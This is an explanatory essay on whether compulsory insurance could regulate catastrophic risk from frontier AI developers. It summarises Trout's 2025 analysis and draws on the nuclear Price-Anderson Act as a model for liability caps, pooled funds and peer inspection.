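Insurers have a reason to care about rare disasters before they happen, since they will have to pay for them. But insurance also gives policyholders less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when the first effect is larger than the second. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

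Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would halve that chance. It is well worth buying, because it prevents $50 million of expected harm each year.

| Insurance | What the safeguard saves the developer each year | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million, because it can lose only $1 billion | No |
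| Compulsory $10 billion cover, with a premium that reflects its precautions | $50 million | Yes |
| Compulsory $10 billion cover at the same premium for everyone | Nothing | No |

Compulsory insurance can solve the judgment-proof problem, but only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. If every developer pays the same premium, each has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

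Insurers can reduce risk by inspecting their customers, refusing to cover dangerous ones, making customers pay part of each loss, enforcing private safety codes and funding safety research. Trout also collects cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information. He concludes that insurance can help most where other pressures are weak, especially for catastrophes that hurt people who are not the insured company's customers. Whether it succeeds depends on the type of risk, policyholder and insurer, and on the structure of the market.

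For frontier AI, Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, with cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut, and none that could benefit from research it paid for. The law would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, because that company would only be insuring itself. A mutual would also give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' safety. However, it would bring fierce competitors together to discuss their weaknesses, and they might agree to be lenient with one another.

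The market is unlikely to produce this arrangement on its own. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In response to the objection that nobody can price AI catastrophes, Trout offers, among other arguments, case studies of other catastrophes that insurers have learned to cover, including nuclear accidents.

### Nuclear power's bargain

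The United States has combined licensing, insurance and limited liability for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers at the time would cover only $60 million per reactor, while a government study estimated that a severe accident could do $7 billion of damage. Congress added $500 million of public money and capped total liability at the combined $560 million. Reactors also needed a federal licence, which the government could refuse or withdraw.

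The industry has since taken over the government's share. Each site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, plus a small surcharge. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, although Congress has promised to consider further help for victims. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065.

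Victims of a serious accident get some advantages in return. If the regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the companies give up their main defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The fund is also in place before an accident happens. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers began paying evacuated families within days, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

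Courts have had to decide how the licence affects lawsuits. Karen Silkwood, who worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, was contaminated in 1974 and died in a car crash soon afterwards. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court let her estate seek punitive damages under state law, even though only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. Congress amended the Act in 1988, and federal appeals courts have since held that federal limits on radiation define the duty of care, so a plant that stays within those limits now has, in effect, a full defence.

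Critics see the cap as a subsidy, because reactor owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents. The size of the subsidy is very uncertain. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor, and Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected this in 1998 to about $2 million. The cap may also be far too low. In 2016, Japan's government estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, which was nearly $190 billion and more than ten times the American fund.

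Damages probably do little to make a reactor's owner careful, because other reactor owners help pay them. Its own losses from an accident give it a stronger reason. Three Mile Island's owner lost a nearly new reactor and faced a clean-up of about $1 billion. Sharing the damages gave owners a reason to watch one another. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from other plants to inspect each member and grade its performance.

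A similar fund for AI would be affordable. Eight frontier developers could match the $16 billion by promising $2 billion each, and they could inspect one another as reactor owners do. But a developer may keep its data centres and its model even if the model causes a disaster elsewhere, so it would not fear losing them as a reactor owner fears losing the plant. Preventing disasters would therefore depend more on licensing, and AI regulators know much less about what makes a model safe than nuclear regulators know about reactors.

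Price-Anderson is also a useful standard for judging safe harbours. It limited nuclear companies' liability, but they had to obtain a licence, accept inspections and guarantee money for victims. SB 3444 would have protected AI developers from all negligence claims after a catastrophe if they had published two documents, and it would have provided no fund for victims.
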